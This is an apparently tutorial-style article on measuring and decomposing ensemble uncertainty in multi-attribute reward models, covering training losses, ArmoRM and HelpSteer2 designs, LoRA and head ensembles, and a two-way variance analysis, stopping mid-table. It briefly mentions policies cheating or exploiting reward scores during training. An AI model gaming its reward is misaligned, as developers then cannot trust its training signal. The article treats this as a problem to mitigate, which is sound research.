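# Ensemble uncertainty in multi-attribute reward models: measuring it, reading it and reducing it

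## Reward models that score several attributes, and why their scores vary

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and scores how good the response is. Developers train it on human or AI judgements of earlier responses and then use it in place of the judges, who could not read every response that a training run produces. Most reward models return a single score, but a multi-attribute reward model returns one for each named quality, such as helpfulness, correctness or coherence. A weighted sum then combines these attribute scores into one composite score.

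Two copies of a reward model trained with different random seeds or different samples of the data will usually give somewhat different scores to the same response. A set of such copies is an ensemble, and each copy is an ensemble member. The spread of scores across members gives an idea of how much a score depends on chance differences in training rather than on the response. In a multi-attribute model, this can differ from one attribute to the next.

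### Training on comparisons and training on ratings

The usual training data are comparisons: an annotator reads two responses to one prompt and picks the better. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952, links the scores to the probability of each choice. For a prompt $x$, two responses $y$ and $y'$ and a reward function $r$,

$$p(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

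Two responses with equal scores each have a probability of one half of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a probability of about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Training minimises $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$, averaged over the data, where $y^+$ is the response the annotator preferred and $y^-$ is the other.

Only the difference between the two scores enters this loss. Adding any constant $C(x)$ to all the scores for a prompt therefore doesn't change the fit, so two ensemble members can match the data equally well and still differ by several points. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem and adds a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty in reward models, uses the same penalty and warns that without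 it the standard deviation across members can be artificially large.

Multi-attribute models mostly learn from ratings instead. An annotator gives each response a mark on each attribute, and the model learns to predict the marks by least squares:

$$\min_{\theta, W}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\| W^\top f_\theta(x,y) - \mathbf{a} \big\|_2^2 .$$

Here $f_\theta(x,y)$ is the vector that the backbone language model computes from the prompt and response, $\mathbf{a}$ is the list of marks, and each column of $W$ is the head for one attribute. The marks determine the level of the scores as well as the differences between them, so regression heads don't have the free constant of the Bradley–Terry model. An ensemble member trained on limited data can still give scores that are slightly too high or too low overall.

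Regression on ratings and Bradley–Terry training on preferences produce reward models of similar quality. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected both kinds of label on the same responses and tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. Regression on five attributes reached 92.4% accuracy and regression on helpfulness alone 93.0%. The plain Bradley–Terry loss reached 91.5%, and a version that weights each pair by the strength of the preference reached 92.7%. The extra attributes therefore did not improve accuracy on this test. The main reasons to use them are interpretability and robustness during later training. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, argue that a language model finds it harder to cheat several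 scores at once than one. They also found that attribute heads tend to be weaker scorers because detailed ratings are scarce. In one of their experiments, combining a separately trained multi-attribute model with a single-score model did worse than using the single-score model alone.

### Five heads and nineteen heads

The simpler of two common designs is a large language model with one linear layer on top, which turns the representation of the response's final token into five scores, one for each attribute. The ratings come from *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a public NVIDIA dataset of 10,681 prompts with two responses each. At least three annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on the same five attributes as in the dataset's predecessor, *HelpSteer* (2023): helpfulness, correctness, coherence (how clear and consistent the response is), complexity (how much expertise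 the writing takes) and verbosity. Wang and colleagues found that a composite score of 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence, with no weight on complexity or verbosity, best separated good from bad responses on RewardBench.

Coherence ratings in this dataset are high and vary little, because the models that wrote the responses were nearly always coherent. The mean is 3.64 out of 4, and the standard deviation is 0.65, compared with 1.27 for helpfulness. Annotators also agreed less about coherence than about helpfulness. After all filtering, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.43 for coherence and 0.79 for helpfulness. A coherence head therefore learns from responses that differ little in coherence and have fairly noisy labels.

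*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces the second design, ArmoRM. It draws on eight datasets and has 19 heads: five for the HelpSteer attributes, five for attributes from UltraFeedback (a large set of ratings by GPT-4), five for computer code, one for safety and three for general quality. The designers kept similar attributes from different datasets separate because different judges had applied different rubrics, and they rescaled all ratings to run from 0 to 1. They froze an existing Bradley–Terry reward model with 8 billion parameters and fitted only the final linear layer, using an ordinary regression solver on a CPU.

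ArmoRM weights its attribute scores differently for each prompt. A small gating network takes the backbone's representation of the prompt and returns 19 non-negative weights that sum to one, so safety can count heavily for a dangerous request and hardly at all for a mathematics problem. The gating network learns from pairwise preferences with the Bradley–Terry loss, while the backbone and the heads stay frozen. Because most of the 19 scores correlate with length, ArmoRM subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each score before weighting them, $r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i r_{\text{verbose}}$, with $\lambda_i$ set so that the adjusted score no longer correlates with verbosity on a reference dataset. Any instability in the verbosity head therefore passes into every score with a non-zero $\lambda_i$.

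Because the weights depend on the prompt, the same coherence gap can matter a great deal for one prompt and very little for another. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining the insides of reward models, therefore does not summarise ArmoRM's gate as a single direction in the model's internal space. A model can also combine these designs. Lou and colleagues' released model puts an ArmoRM-style gate on top of the five HelpSteer2 attributes, according to Hugging Face's *URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B* page.

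### What the scores are for

Developers use the composite score to choose among responses or to train the policy, the language model whose behaviour they want to improve.

- Best-of-n selection draws $n$ responses from the policy and returns the one with the highest score. The policy itself does not change.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on pairs, raising the probability of the better response relative to the worse. It needs no reward model if people have labelled the pairs, but in its iterative form a reward model does the labelling. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per prompt and paired the highest composite score with the lowest.
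- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning method. It maximises the expected score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, $\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, where KL measures the distance between two probability distributions.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of responses to each prompt and rewards each according to how far its score lies above or below the group's average.

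Best-of-n, DPO pairs and GRPO depend only on comparisons among responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of those responses' scores has no effect. The effect on PPO is less clear. Wang and colleagues argue that the arbitrary prompt constants in Bradley–Terry models make training harder, because a response that scores 4 on one prompt may be no better than one that scores 2 on another. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) prove in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* that such constants have no effect when policy updates are small. Both can be right, because the proof concerns an idealised update with exact averages over all responses, whereas PPO must estimate each prompt's typical score from a few samples during training.

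### The grid of scores

In an ensemble of multi-attribute reward models, member $m$ gives a score $s_{p,i,a,m}$ on attribute $a$ to response $i$ to prompt $p$. With 200 prompts, eight responses per prompt, five attributes and four members, there are 32,000 scores. Each response belongs to one prompt, so the third response to one prompt doesn't correspond to the third response to another. The members and attributes are the same for every prompt and response.

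The smallest useful piece of the grid is one prompt and one attribute. The following coherence scores, on the 0–4 scale, are constructed:

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Response B | 3.1 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| A minus B | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

Member 1's scores in the first column differ because the responses differ, with A scoring 0.3 higher than B. The first row shows the three members scoring the same response, A, at 3.4, 3.0 and 3.2. Members 1 and 2 differ by exactly 0.4 on both responses. This constant difference is a member offset, and it doesn't affect how they rank the responses. Members 1 and 3 have the same average score, 3.25, but rank the responses in opposite orders. Disagreement that remains after the offsets are removed is residual disagreement. The variance formulas that separate member offsets from residual disagreement come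 later.

The distinction matters a great deal in real ensembles, at least those that give a single score. Banerjee and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, with scores on a 1–20 scale. They computed the variance across the ten models of the preferred response's score, and of the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores. On RewardBench's reasoning prompts, the score variance averaged 4.71 and the gap variance 0.09. If the members' errors on the two responses were independent and of similar size, the gap would have about twice the variance of a single score, so nearly all of the spread came from offsets common to both responses. On the chat prompts the figures were 4.22 and 2.37, so much of the disagreement remained in the gap. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports raw-score variances from 3 to 14 across ten independently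 trained heads on one shared foundation. Such variances are hard to interpret until the offsets are removed. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a successor to the benchmark, avoids the problem when comparing different reward models by converting their scores to ranks within each prompt.

Accuracy tests do not reveal residual disagreement either. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 single-score models per task and size, combining five pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning seeds. Their accuracy on held-out comparisons for summarisation and helpful dialogue had a standard deviation below one percentage point. Yet when two models from different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Near-ties must account for some of these disagreements, but they would not explain why models from other pretraining seeds gave the winning responses markedly lower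 scores than the selecting model did.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Statisticians distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty about a score. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or training, and more data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation in the labels themselves. If competent annotators give the same response a 3 and a 4 for coherence, a larger dataset will allow a more precise estimate of that split but won't remove it. Of the causes of unstable scores that Banerjee and colleagues list, small preference datasets and the randomness of short training runs are epistemic, while diversity of opinion among raters is aleatoric.

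Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, built a multi-attribute model that estimates both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Each head returns a mean and a standard deviation, and the standard deviation represents aleatoric uncertainty. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, they trained three such models with different seeds and took the largest difference between any two. They computed that difference on the combined reward, so it doesn't show whether the models disagreed about coherence or correctness. They also acknowledge that the two kinds of uncertainty are usually hard to tell apart. One reason is that when data are few, noisy labels push each model in a slightly different direction, so some of the annotators' disagreement appears as disagreement among the models.

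Agreement among ensemble members does not guarantee that a score is right. Eisenstein and colleagues show an example in which every member of their ensemble rated a long-winded reply well, although it failed to answer the question. Members trained on the same data, and often built on the same backbone, can share an error, and their scores will then differ little even though they are wrong.

### Would a retrained model agree?

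Suppose a reward model scores response A 0.3 higher than response B on coherence. If the developer trained the model again, would A still score higher?

The meaning of a 0.3 gap in coherence scores depends first on the scale. On HelpSteer2's 0–4 scale, it is a little under half the standard deviation of all coherence ratings. ArmoRM's coherence head was trained on ratings rescaled to 0–1, where the same gap corresponds to 1.2 points on the original scale, a very large difference.

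How much the gap varies from one training run to another also matters. Suppose that on the 0–4 scale it averages 0.3 over many retrainings and is roughly normally distributed. If its standard deviation is 0.1, a retrained model will reverse the order about once in 700 times. With a standard deviation of 0.3 the chance is 16%, and with 0.6 it is 31%. A single trained model can't provide an estimate of the standard deviation, because its gap is only one draw from the distribution. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) describes how to estimate it directly for single scores, by training ten reward models on the same comparisons in different orders and taking the mean and standard deviation of the gap for every pair.

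The effect of a reversal on the total score depends on how the attributes are weighted. With the HelpSteer2 weights, a coherence gap of 0.3 adds 0.135 to the total, and a correctness gap of 0.17 in the other direction would cancel it. When two responses are about equally helpful and correct, the coherence score determines which one wins, even if retraining the model would reverse the result.

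## Building the ensemble

Whether a retrained reward model would agree with the original depends on what the developer changes, which can be as small as the random seed for the final layer or as large as the pretrained language model itself. An ensemble can therefore reveal only the kinds of uncertainty that come from what varies between its members.

### Separately trained members

The most thorough option is to pretrain a new language model for every member. Eisenstein and colleagues did this with T5, a family of language models, at three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The pretraining seed determined both the initial weights and the sample of text, so the members could develop different internal representations before they saw any preference data. These ensembles were more diverse than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed. Most developers can't afford to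 pretrain a large model five times, but they can start the members from different published models.

Starting every member from one pretrained model and fine-tuning each separately takes much less compute than pretraining each member. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, copied a pretrained model for each member, replaced its final layer with a randomly initialised one and fine-tuned the entire network on comparisons between summaries. Every layer could therefore differ between members, yet their disagreement was only weakly related to their errors. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too alike because they came from one pretrained model. A reward model with little training data must stay close to its pretrained starting point, which also limits how far the members can differ. *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) uses separately fine-tuned members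 as its gold standard for uncertainty, but these also start from one pretrained backbone.

Gleave and Irving varied the data as well. For each member, they gave every comparison a fixed weight of 2 or 0 with equal probability, so each member learned from a different half of the data. The ordinary bootstrap draws examples with replacement and leaves out about 37% of them. In both schemes the weights have a mean of 1 and a variance of about 1, so on a large dataset they should produce a similar spread across members. Bootstrapping shows how much the scores depend on which examples are in the dataset, but it cannot reveal a bias shared by all the labels. In Gleave and Irving's tests, disagreement tended to track error slightly better with bootstrapping, but the confidence intervals overlapped.

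### Members that share a backbone

Five separate copies of an 8-billion-parameter model take up about 80 GB at 16-bit precision, before any memory for training. To avoid this cost, Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, proposed keeping one copy of the backbone and giving each member a low-rank adapter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and learns a small correction for member $k$:

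$$W_k = W + B_k A_k .$$

$B_k$ has only $r$ columns and $A_k$ has $r$ rows, so with $r = 16$ the correction to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 131,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million. In the usual initialisation $B_k$ is zero, so all members begin with the same backbone and become different only during training.

Adapters save memory but little computation, because the backbone has to run once for each adapter. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (Şuteu and Şerban, 2026) compared four-member ensembles of image classifiers. The LoRA ensemble had 88.5 million parameters and the ensemble of separate models had 343.5 million, but both needed about four times the arithmetic of a single model.

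In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that adapters performed poorly on a backbone that had never learned to predict rewards. They therefore first fine-tuned the whole backbone together with three linear heads on one preference dataset, then gave each head its own adapter and trained the heads and adapters on another dataset. The ensemble members share whatever the backbone learned in the initial fine-tuning, including its errors. Policies trained with this ensemble scored 4.35 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, compared with 4.20 for policies trained with three heads on a shared backbone without adapters. The standard errors were 0.12 and 0.10, so the difference is too small to show which design is better.

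Different random initialisations may not make adapters different enough. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) reports that plain LoRA reward ensembles estimated uncertainty poorly, and proposes a training loss term that pushes the members apart. The method joins the members' adapter matrices into one large matrix, which has the same rank as a single adapter if the members are identical and a higher rank if they differ. Because rank is a whole number and gives no gradient, the method instead maximises the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. Different weights do not guarantee usefully different scores, and forcing members apart can make them worse. In one of Şuteu and Şerban's image experiments, an intermediate level of diversity gave the best balance of accuracy and calibration.

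The ensembles that need the least compute and memory train only small heads on a frozen backbone. The backbone processes each response once, and every head computes its score from the same final representation. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* builds a ten-head ensemble by partly training a full reward model based on Gemma-2B, attaching nine more heads, freezing the backbone and training only the heads. The ten heads have 20,480 parameters in total. The whole ensemble takes up 9.34 GB, while ten separate models would need about 93 GB.

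Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained model. Dropout sets a random selection of activations to zero, normally just during training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it switched on afterwards and scores each response several times with different random masks. For a linear head with weights $w_j$, activations $z_j$ and dropout rate $p$, with the usual rescaling of the surviving activations, the variance across masks is

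$$\operatorname{Var}(s) = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j w_j^2 z_j^2 .$$

With the weights held fixed, raising $p$ from 0.01 to 0.1 makes the standard deviation 3.3 times as large. The spread therefore depends directly on a setting the developer chose, and more training data does not necessarily reduce it. The spread measures how sensitive one model is to losing some of its features, which may differ a good deal from how much retraining the model would change the response's score.

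The table compares these options for an ensemble of $K$ members. The backbone has $M$ parameters, each adapter has $A$, and each full set of heads has $L$.

| What differs | Variation it reveals | What stays hidden | Parameters | Backbone runs per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed | Different learned representations | Biases in the shared labels | $K(M+L)$ | $K$ |
| Fine-tuning seed | Final-layer initialisation and data order | Effects of pretraining and of the data sample | $K(M+L)$ | $K$ |
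| Bootstrapped data | Which labelled examples each member saw | Biases throughout the dataset | Same as without bootstrapping | Same as without bootstrapping |
| Adapter and heads | Limited changes to the features | Effects of pretraining, larger changes to the features | $M+K(A+L)$ | $K$ |
| Heads only | Different uses of the same features | All variation in the features | $M+KL$ | 1 |
| Dropout mask before the heads | Sensitivity to missing features | Most effects of retraining | $M+L$ | 1 |

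### How RewardUQ measures uncertainty

*RewardUQ* takes the mean score of the $K$ members as the reward and their standard deviation as the uncertainty:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k(x,y), \qquad u(x,y) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k(x,y)-r(x,y)\big)^2 }.$$

For its ensembles of heads and of adapters, it adds two regularisers to the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(\theta_k) + \frac{\lambda}{d}\big\|\theta_k-\theta_k^{\text{init}}\big\|_2^2 + \frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)}\big(r_k(x,y^+)+r_k(x,y^-)\big)^2\Big].$$

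The $\lambda$ term keeps each member's $d$ parameters near their own random starting values. Without this anchor, heads trained on the same data can all collapse to the same solution. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) uses the same term in a system that selects responses for annotation. It reduces the term's weight as it collects more data, because the risk of collapse is greatest early in training, when gradients are large. For LoRA members with the usual initialisation, the anchor also pulls $B_k$ back towards zero, where the backbones are identical, so it mainly preserves differences between the heads.

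The $\gamma$ term is the penalty from the previous section that centres the rewards around zero. It would harm attribute heads trained on ratings, because it would pull their scores away from the 0–4 ratings they are supposed to predict. *RewardUQ* found that the best settings for ensembles of heads had $\lambda = 0$ for some base models and $\gamma = 0$ for others.

### What RewardUQ found

The comparison covers four methods: 20 small neural-network heads on a frozen backbone, eight rank-16 LoRA adapters, Monte Carlo dropout with 20 masks, and a Bayesian linear head. The dropout method uses a policy trained with DPO and computes the reward from the ratio of the trained model's probability for a response to the original model's. The Bayesian method trains one linear head and computes uncertainty as $\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$, where $z$ is the response's representation and $H$ summarises the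 differences between responses in the training data. The uncertainty is large when $z$ points in a direction in which the training pairs rarely differed.

The researchers started from the general-purpose Qwen 3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of Qwen 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters that its developers had already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The LoRA and dropout experiments stopped at 4 billion parameters because of the compute they required. The researchers tuned each method on about 62,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, repeated the training on two other datasets of about 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested the results on RewardBench.

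They gave each score an interval $r \pm \beta u$ and called a prediction confident if the intervals of the two responses did not overlap. Their ranking score rewards confident correct predictions (CT, as a share of all predictions) and penalises confident false ones (CF):

$$\text{RS}_\alpha = \frac{\text{CT}}{a+\alpha(1-a)} - \frac{\text{CF}}{(1-a)+\alpha a},$$

where $a$ is accuracy and $\alpha = 0.2$. In a constructed case with 80% accuracy, 40% confident correct and 4% confident false predictions, the score is 0.48 − 0.11 = 0.37. If the confident false predictions rise to 10%, it falls to 0.20.

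Two more measures concern calibration. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the predicted probability of a preference and its observed frequency. Expected bound calibration error (EBCE) counts only cases where the observed frequency falls outside the predicted bounds, so an ensemble with very wide bounds can have a low EBCE.

The starting model mattered most. Both frozen-backbone methods, the ensemble of heads and the Bayesian head, improved greatly when they started from Skywork-Reward-V2. When they started from the general-purpose Qwen 3, they ranked below LoRA and dropout, which can adapt the features to the task. The Bayesian head ranked highest in most settings but ranked below the ensemble of heads on UltraFeedback. Gains shrank as models grew, which the researchers attribute to larger models being overconfident. ECE generally stayed below 0.10 and EBCE below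 0.04, although EBCE rose sharply for the ensemble of heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

These results concern single scores, and the researchers did not test whether the uncertainty helps in policy training. The overlap test also treats the two responses' uncertainties separately, although much of the disagreement may come from offsets that cancel when the responses are compared. In the three-member coherence example from the previous section, response A has a mean of 3.20 and a standard deviation of 0.20, and response B has a mean of 3.03 and a standard deviation of 0.31. The overlap test adds the two standard deviations to get 0.51, but the gap between the scores has a standard deviation of only 0.23. The test can therefore indicate high uncertainty about a comparison on which the ensemble's members largely agree.

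### What changes with several attributes

Each member of a multi-attribute ensemble should produce the full set of attribute scores. Training five coherence models and five separate correctness models would show the spread of each attribute, but not whether a member that overrates a response's coherence also overrates its correctness. This matters for the composite score. With attribute weights $w_a$, its variance across members is

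$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\sum_a w_a s_a\Big) = \sum_a w_a^2 \operatorname{Var}(s_a) + 2\sum_{a<b} w_a w_b \operatorname{Cov}(s_a,s_b).$$

If a composite uses the HelpSteer2 weights of 0.65, 0.8 and 0.45, and each attribute's score has a standard deviation of 0.2 across members, the composite's standard deviation is 0.22 if the errors are independent, 0.31 if each pair has a correlation of 0.5, and 0.38 if they are perfectly correlated. Positive correlations are likely when the heads share a representation, because a feature that causes an error in one head can cause errors in the others.

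Linear heads on a frozen backbone have a more serious limitation. Suppose the developer fits each attribute by least squares on the same responses, with label noise of variance $\sigma_a^2$ that doesn't change from one response to another. If $Z$ contains the features of the training responses, the sampling variance of an attribute's score for a response with features $z$ is

$$\operatorname{Var}(s_a) = \sigma_a^2\, z^\top (Z^\top Z)^{-1} z .$$

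Only $\sigma_a^2$ depends on the attribute. The ensemble can therefore show that coherence is noisier than helpfulness overall, but not that a particular response is hard to score for coherence and easy to score for helpfulness. The pattern will be less exact with real data, because label noise varies between responses and ArmoRM's attributes come from different datasets. Members with their own adapters avoid this limit because their features can differ.

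### Why frozen-backbone heads may understate disagreement

If $\theta$ is the backbone and $\phi$ the heads, the variance of a score over complete retrainings has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(s) = \operatorname{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[s\mid\theta]\big) + \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\operatorname{Var}(s\mid\theta)\big].$$

The first part comes from differences between backbones and the second from differences between heads on a given backbone. An ensemble of heads measures only the second, and only for the one backbone it uses. Şuteu and Şerban derive the equivalent split for classifiers and argue that the between-backbone part matters most for unfamiliar inputs, where independently trained backbones diverge. This is a concern for reward models because policy training tends to produce responses unlike those in their training data.

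Their experiments support the argument for images but not for text. They tested an ensemble whose members share the backbone's weights and differ only in their normalisation layers and heads. On a pretrained image model, this ensemble gave a randomly chosen image from a very different dataset a higher uncertainty than a familiar one 80% of the time, compared with 82% for separately fine-tuned members and 86% for LoRA members. On a sentiment-classification task, it reached 75%, the same as separately fine-tuned members, while LoRA members reached 71%.

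Training can also remove the remaining differences between heads. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026), on classifiers for satellite and aerial images, notes that heads with the same frozen features, labels and loss tend to learn similar functions even when their weights differ. In the extreme case of linear regression, the loss has a single minimum unless some features are redundant, so heads with different seeds end up identical if training runs to completion. Refitting ArmoRM's regression heads on the same data with a new seed would therefore change nothing, and only a new data sample or a new backbone would reveal any uncertainty.

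Some evidence favours shared backbones. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained three linear heads together with their common backbone and used the lowest of the three scores as the reward. The resulting policy did about as well as one trained with three separate reward models. This shows that a shared-backbone ensemble, which takes less compute, can be good enough for training a policy, but not that its members disagree as much as separate models would. Ahmed and colleagues also describe Gleave and Irving's members as linear heads on one backbone, but each had its own fully fine-tuned network. Gleave and Irving's weak results are therefore a warning about separate fine-tuning as well.

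### How many members

Ahmed and colleagues used three members because earlier work had found no benefit from four or five, and they suggest that three may be the best number. They wanted a reward that a policy could not easily exploit, but estimating a standard deviation takes more members. If members' scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate with three members, from 0.6 to 2.9 times with five, from 0.7 to 1.8 times with ten, and from 0.8 to 1.5 times with twenty. Averaging over many prompts makes the estimate for a whole attribute considerably more precise, so five members may be enough to compare uncertainty between attributes but too few to judge it for a single response.

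Adding members to an ensemble helps only if they differ. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports an experiment with a text model that labels several concepts, a task fairly close to attribute scoring. Five heads with varied dropout rates and adapter ranks gave a better signal of epistemic uncertainty than fifteen heads with identical settings.

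### A minimum set-up

A reasonable minimum is five members on a backbone that has already learned to predict rewards. Each member should have its own LoRA adapter, full set of attribute heads, random seed and bootstrap sample. The adapters let the features differ at a modest cost in memory, and the choice of backbone follows *RewardUQ*'s main finding. The developer should resample whole prompts, because two responses to one prompt are related, and keep all the ratings of a response together. For member $k$, the loss on rated responses is then

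$$\mathcal{L}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_{ik}\,\big\|\mathbf{s}_k(x_i,y_i)-\mathbf{a}_i\big\|_2^2 + \frac{\lambda}{d}\big\|h_k-h_k^{\text{init}}\big\|_2^2 ,$$

where $b_{ik}$ is the bootstrap weight, $\mathbf{s}_k$ the vector of attribute scores, $\mathbf{a}_i$ the ratings and $h_k$ the $d$ weights of the heads. It anchors only the heads and has no centring term. A validation set should decide whether $\lambda$ is worth keeping.

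This recommendation rests on studies of single-score reward models and classifiers, none of which tested it on separate attributes. An ensemble built this way also doesn't show how the choice of pretrained model affects the scores. A developer who can train one or two extra models should fine-tune them from a different pretrained model and score the same held-out responses. If their scores differ from the five members' scores much more than the five members' scores differ from one another, the ensemble understates the uncertainty.

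### Signs of a collapsed ensemble

The clearest sign of collapse is that members keep agreeing on inputs where their errors grow. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports this for graph neural networks. When the inputs shifted and errors increased, the members still made nearly the same predictions, and the ensemble improved on a single model's log-likelihood by less than 3%. The equivalent check for a reward ensemble is to remove member offsets, then compare disagreement on ordinary held-out responses with disagreement on unusual ones, such as responses from a heavily trained policy.

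Another check from the same work is to average the members' weights into a single network. If that network performs at least as well as one member, the members may be computing nearly the same function. The test is less informative for reward models, because members fine-tuned from one starting point can often be averaged successfully even when they differ, and averaging linear heads on a frozen backbone always gives exactly the ensemble's mean score. With LoRA, the developer has to average the products $B_kA_k$, since averaging $A_k$ and $B_k$ separately produces a different correction.

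*Uncertainty Estimation using Variance-Gated Distributions* (2025) tracked ensemble diversity during training and found that collapse can also happen gradually. Measuring residual disagreement at several checkpoints will show whether it is disappearing, and on which attributes. *POETS* (2026), which trains an ensemble of policies as LoRA heads on one language model, prevents early collapse by giving the heads a different learning rate from the backbone. In its best run, the members moved far apart within the first 5% of training and then slowly converged. Convergence is appropriate for policies optimized toward the same best answer, but in a reward ensemble, falling disagreement is an improvement only if the members' errors on held-out ratings also fall.

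## Splitting each attribute's variance into response and ensemble parts

The uncertainty share measures how much of the variation in an attribute's scores comes from ensemble members disagreeing about how the responses to a prompt compare. To estimate it, a developer has every member score the same responses, then runs a separate two-way analysis of variance for each attribute. This standard method separates the effects of the rows and columns in a table.

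### The formulas for one prompt

Suppose $M$ members each score $N$ responses to one prompt on one attribute. The score that member $m$ gives response $i$ has four parts:

$$s_{im} = \mu + \rho_i + o_m + e_{im}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average score for the prompt, $\rho_i$ is the amount by which the members in common rate response $i$ above or below that average, $o_m$ is member $m$'s offset, and $e_{im}$ is whatever the other three terms leave over. The response variance $\sigma_\rho^2$ is the variance of $\rho_i$ across responses, and the residual disagreement $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of $e_{im}$. The uncertainty share is

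$$U = \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_e^2 + \sigma_\rho^2}.$$

The developer can estimate both variances from the averages of the table's rows and columns. Let $\bar s_{i\cdot}$ be the average score of response $i$, $\bar s_{\cdot m}$ the average score that member $m$ gives, and $\bar s$ the average of the whole table. The estimated residual is

$$\hat e_{im} = s_{im} - \bar s_{i\cdot} - \bar s_{\cdot m} + \bar s,$$

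and the analysis needs two mean squares, one for responses and one for residuals:

$$MS_R = \frac{M}{N-1}\sum_i (\bar s_{i\cdot} - \bar s)^2, \qquad MS_E = \frac{1}{(N-1)(M-1)}\sum_{i,m} \hat e_{im}^2 .$$

The residuals in each row and column sum to zero, so only $(N-1)(M-1)$ of them can vary freely, which is why $MS_E$ has that divisor.

$MS_E$ estimates residual disagreement directly. It also equals half the variance across members of the score gap between two responses, averaged over all pairs of responses. The variance is halved because each gap contains two residuals, and the offset cancels.

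$MS_R$ needs a correction. The average score of a response contains $\rho_i$, but it also contains the average of $M$ residuals, which has a variance of $\sigma_e^2/M$. The offsets shift every row average by the same amount and so have no effect. The row averages therefore have a variance of $\sigma_\rho^2 + \sigma_e^2/M$, and multiplying by $M$ gives the expected values

$$\mathbb{E}[MS_R] = M\sigma_\rho^2 + \sigma_e^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[MS_E] = \sigma_e^2 .$$

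Solving for the two variances gives the estimates:

$$\hat\sigma_e^2 = MS_E, \qquad \hat\sigma_\rho^2 = \frac{MS_R - MS_E}{M}, \qquad \hat U = \frac{MS_E}{MS_E + (MS_R - MS_E)/M}.$$

Without the subtraction, three members that scored responses at random would appear to detect real differences between the responses, and the share would be about 75% instead of 100%. The derivation assumes that the members' residuals are uncorrelated. An error common to all members is counted in $\rho_i$ and makes the share look too low.

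### A table with a low share

In this made-up table, three ensemble members score the helpfulness of four responses. Response D's score of 5.1 is possible even if the heads were trained on ratings from 0 to 4, because a linear head's output has no upper limit.

| Helpfulness | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Response B | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
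| Response C | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| Response D | 4.0 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

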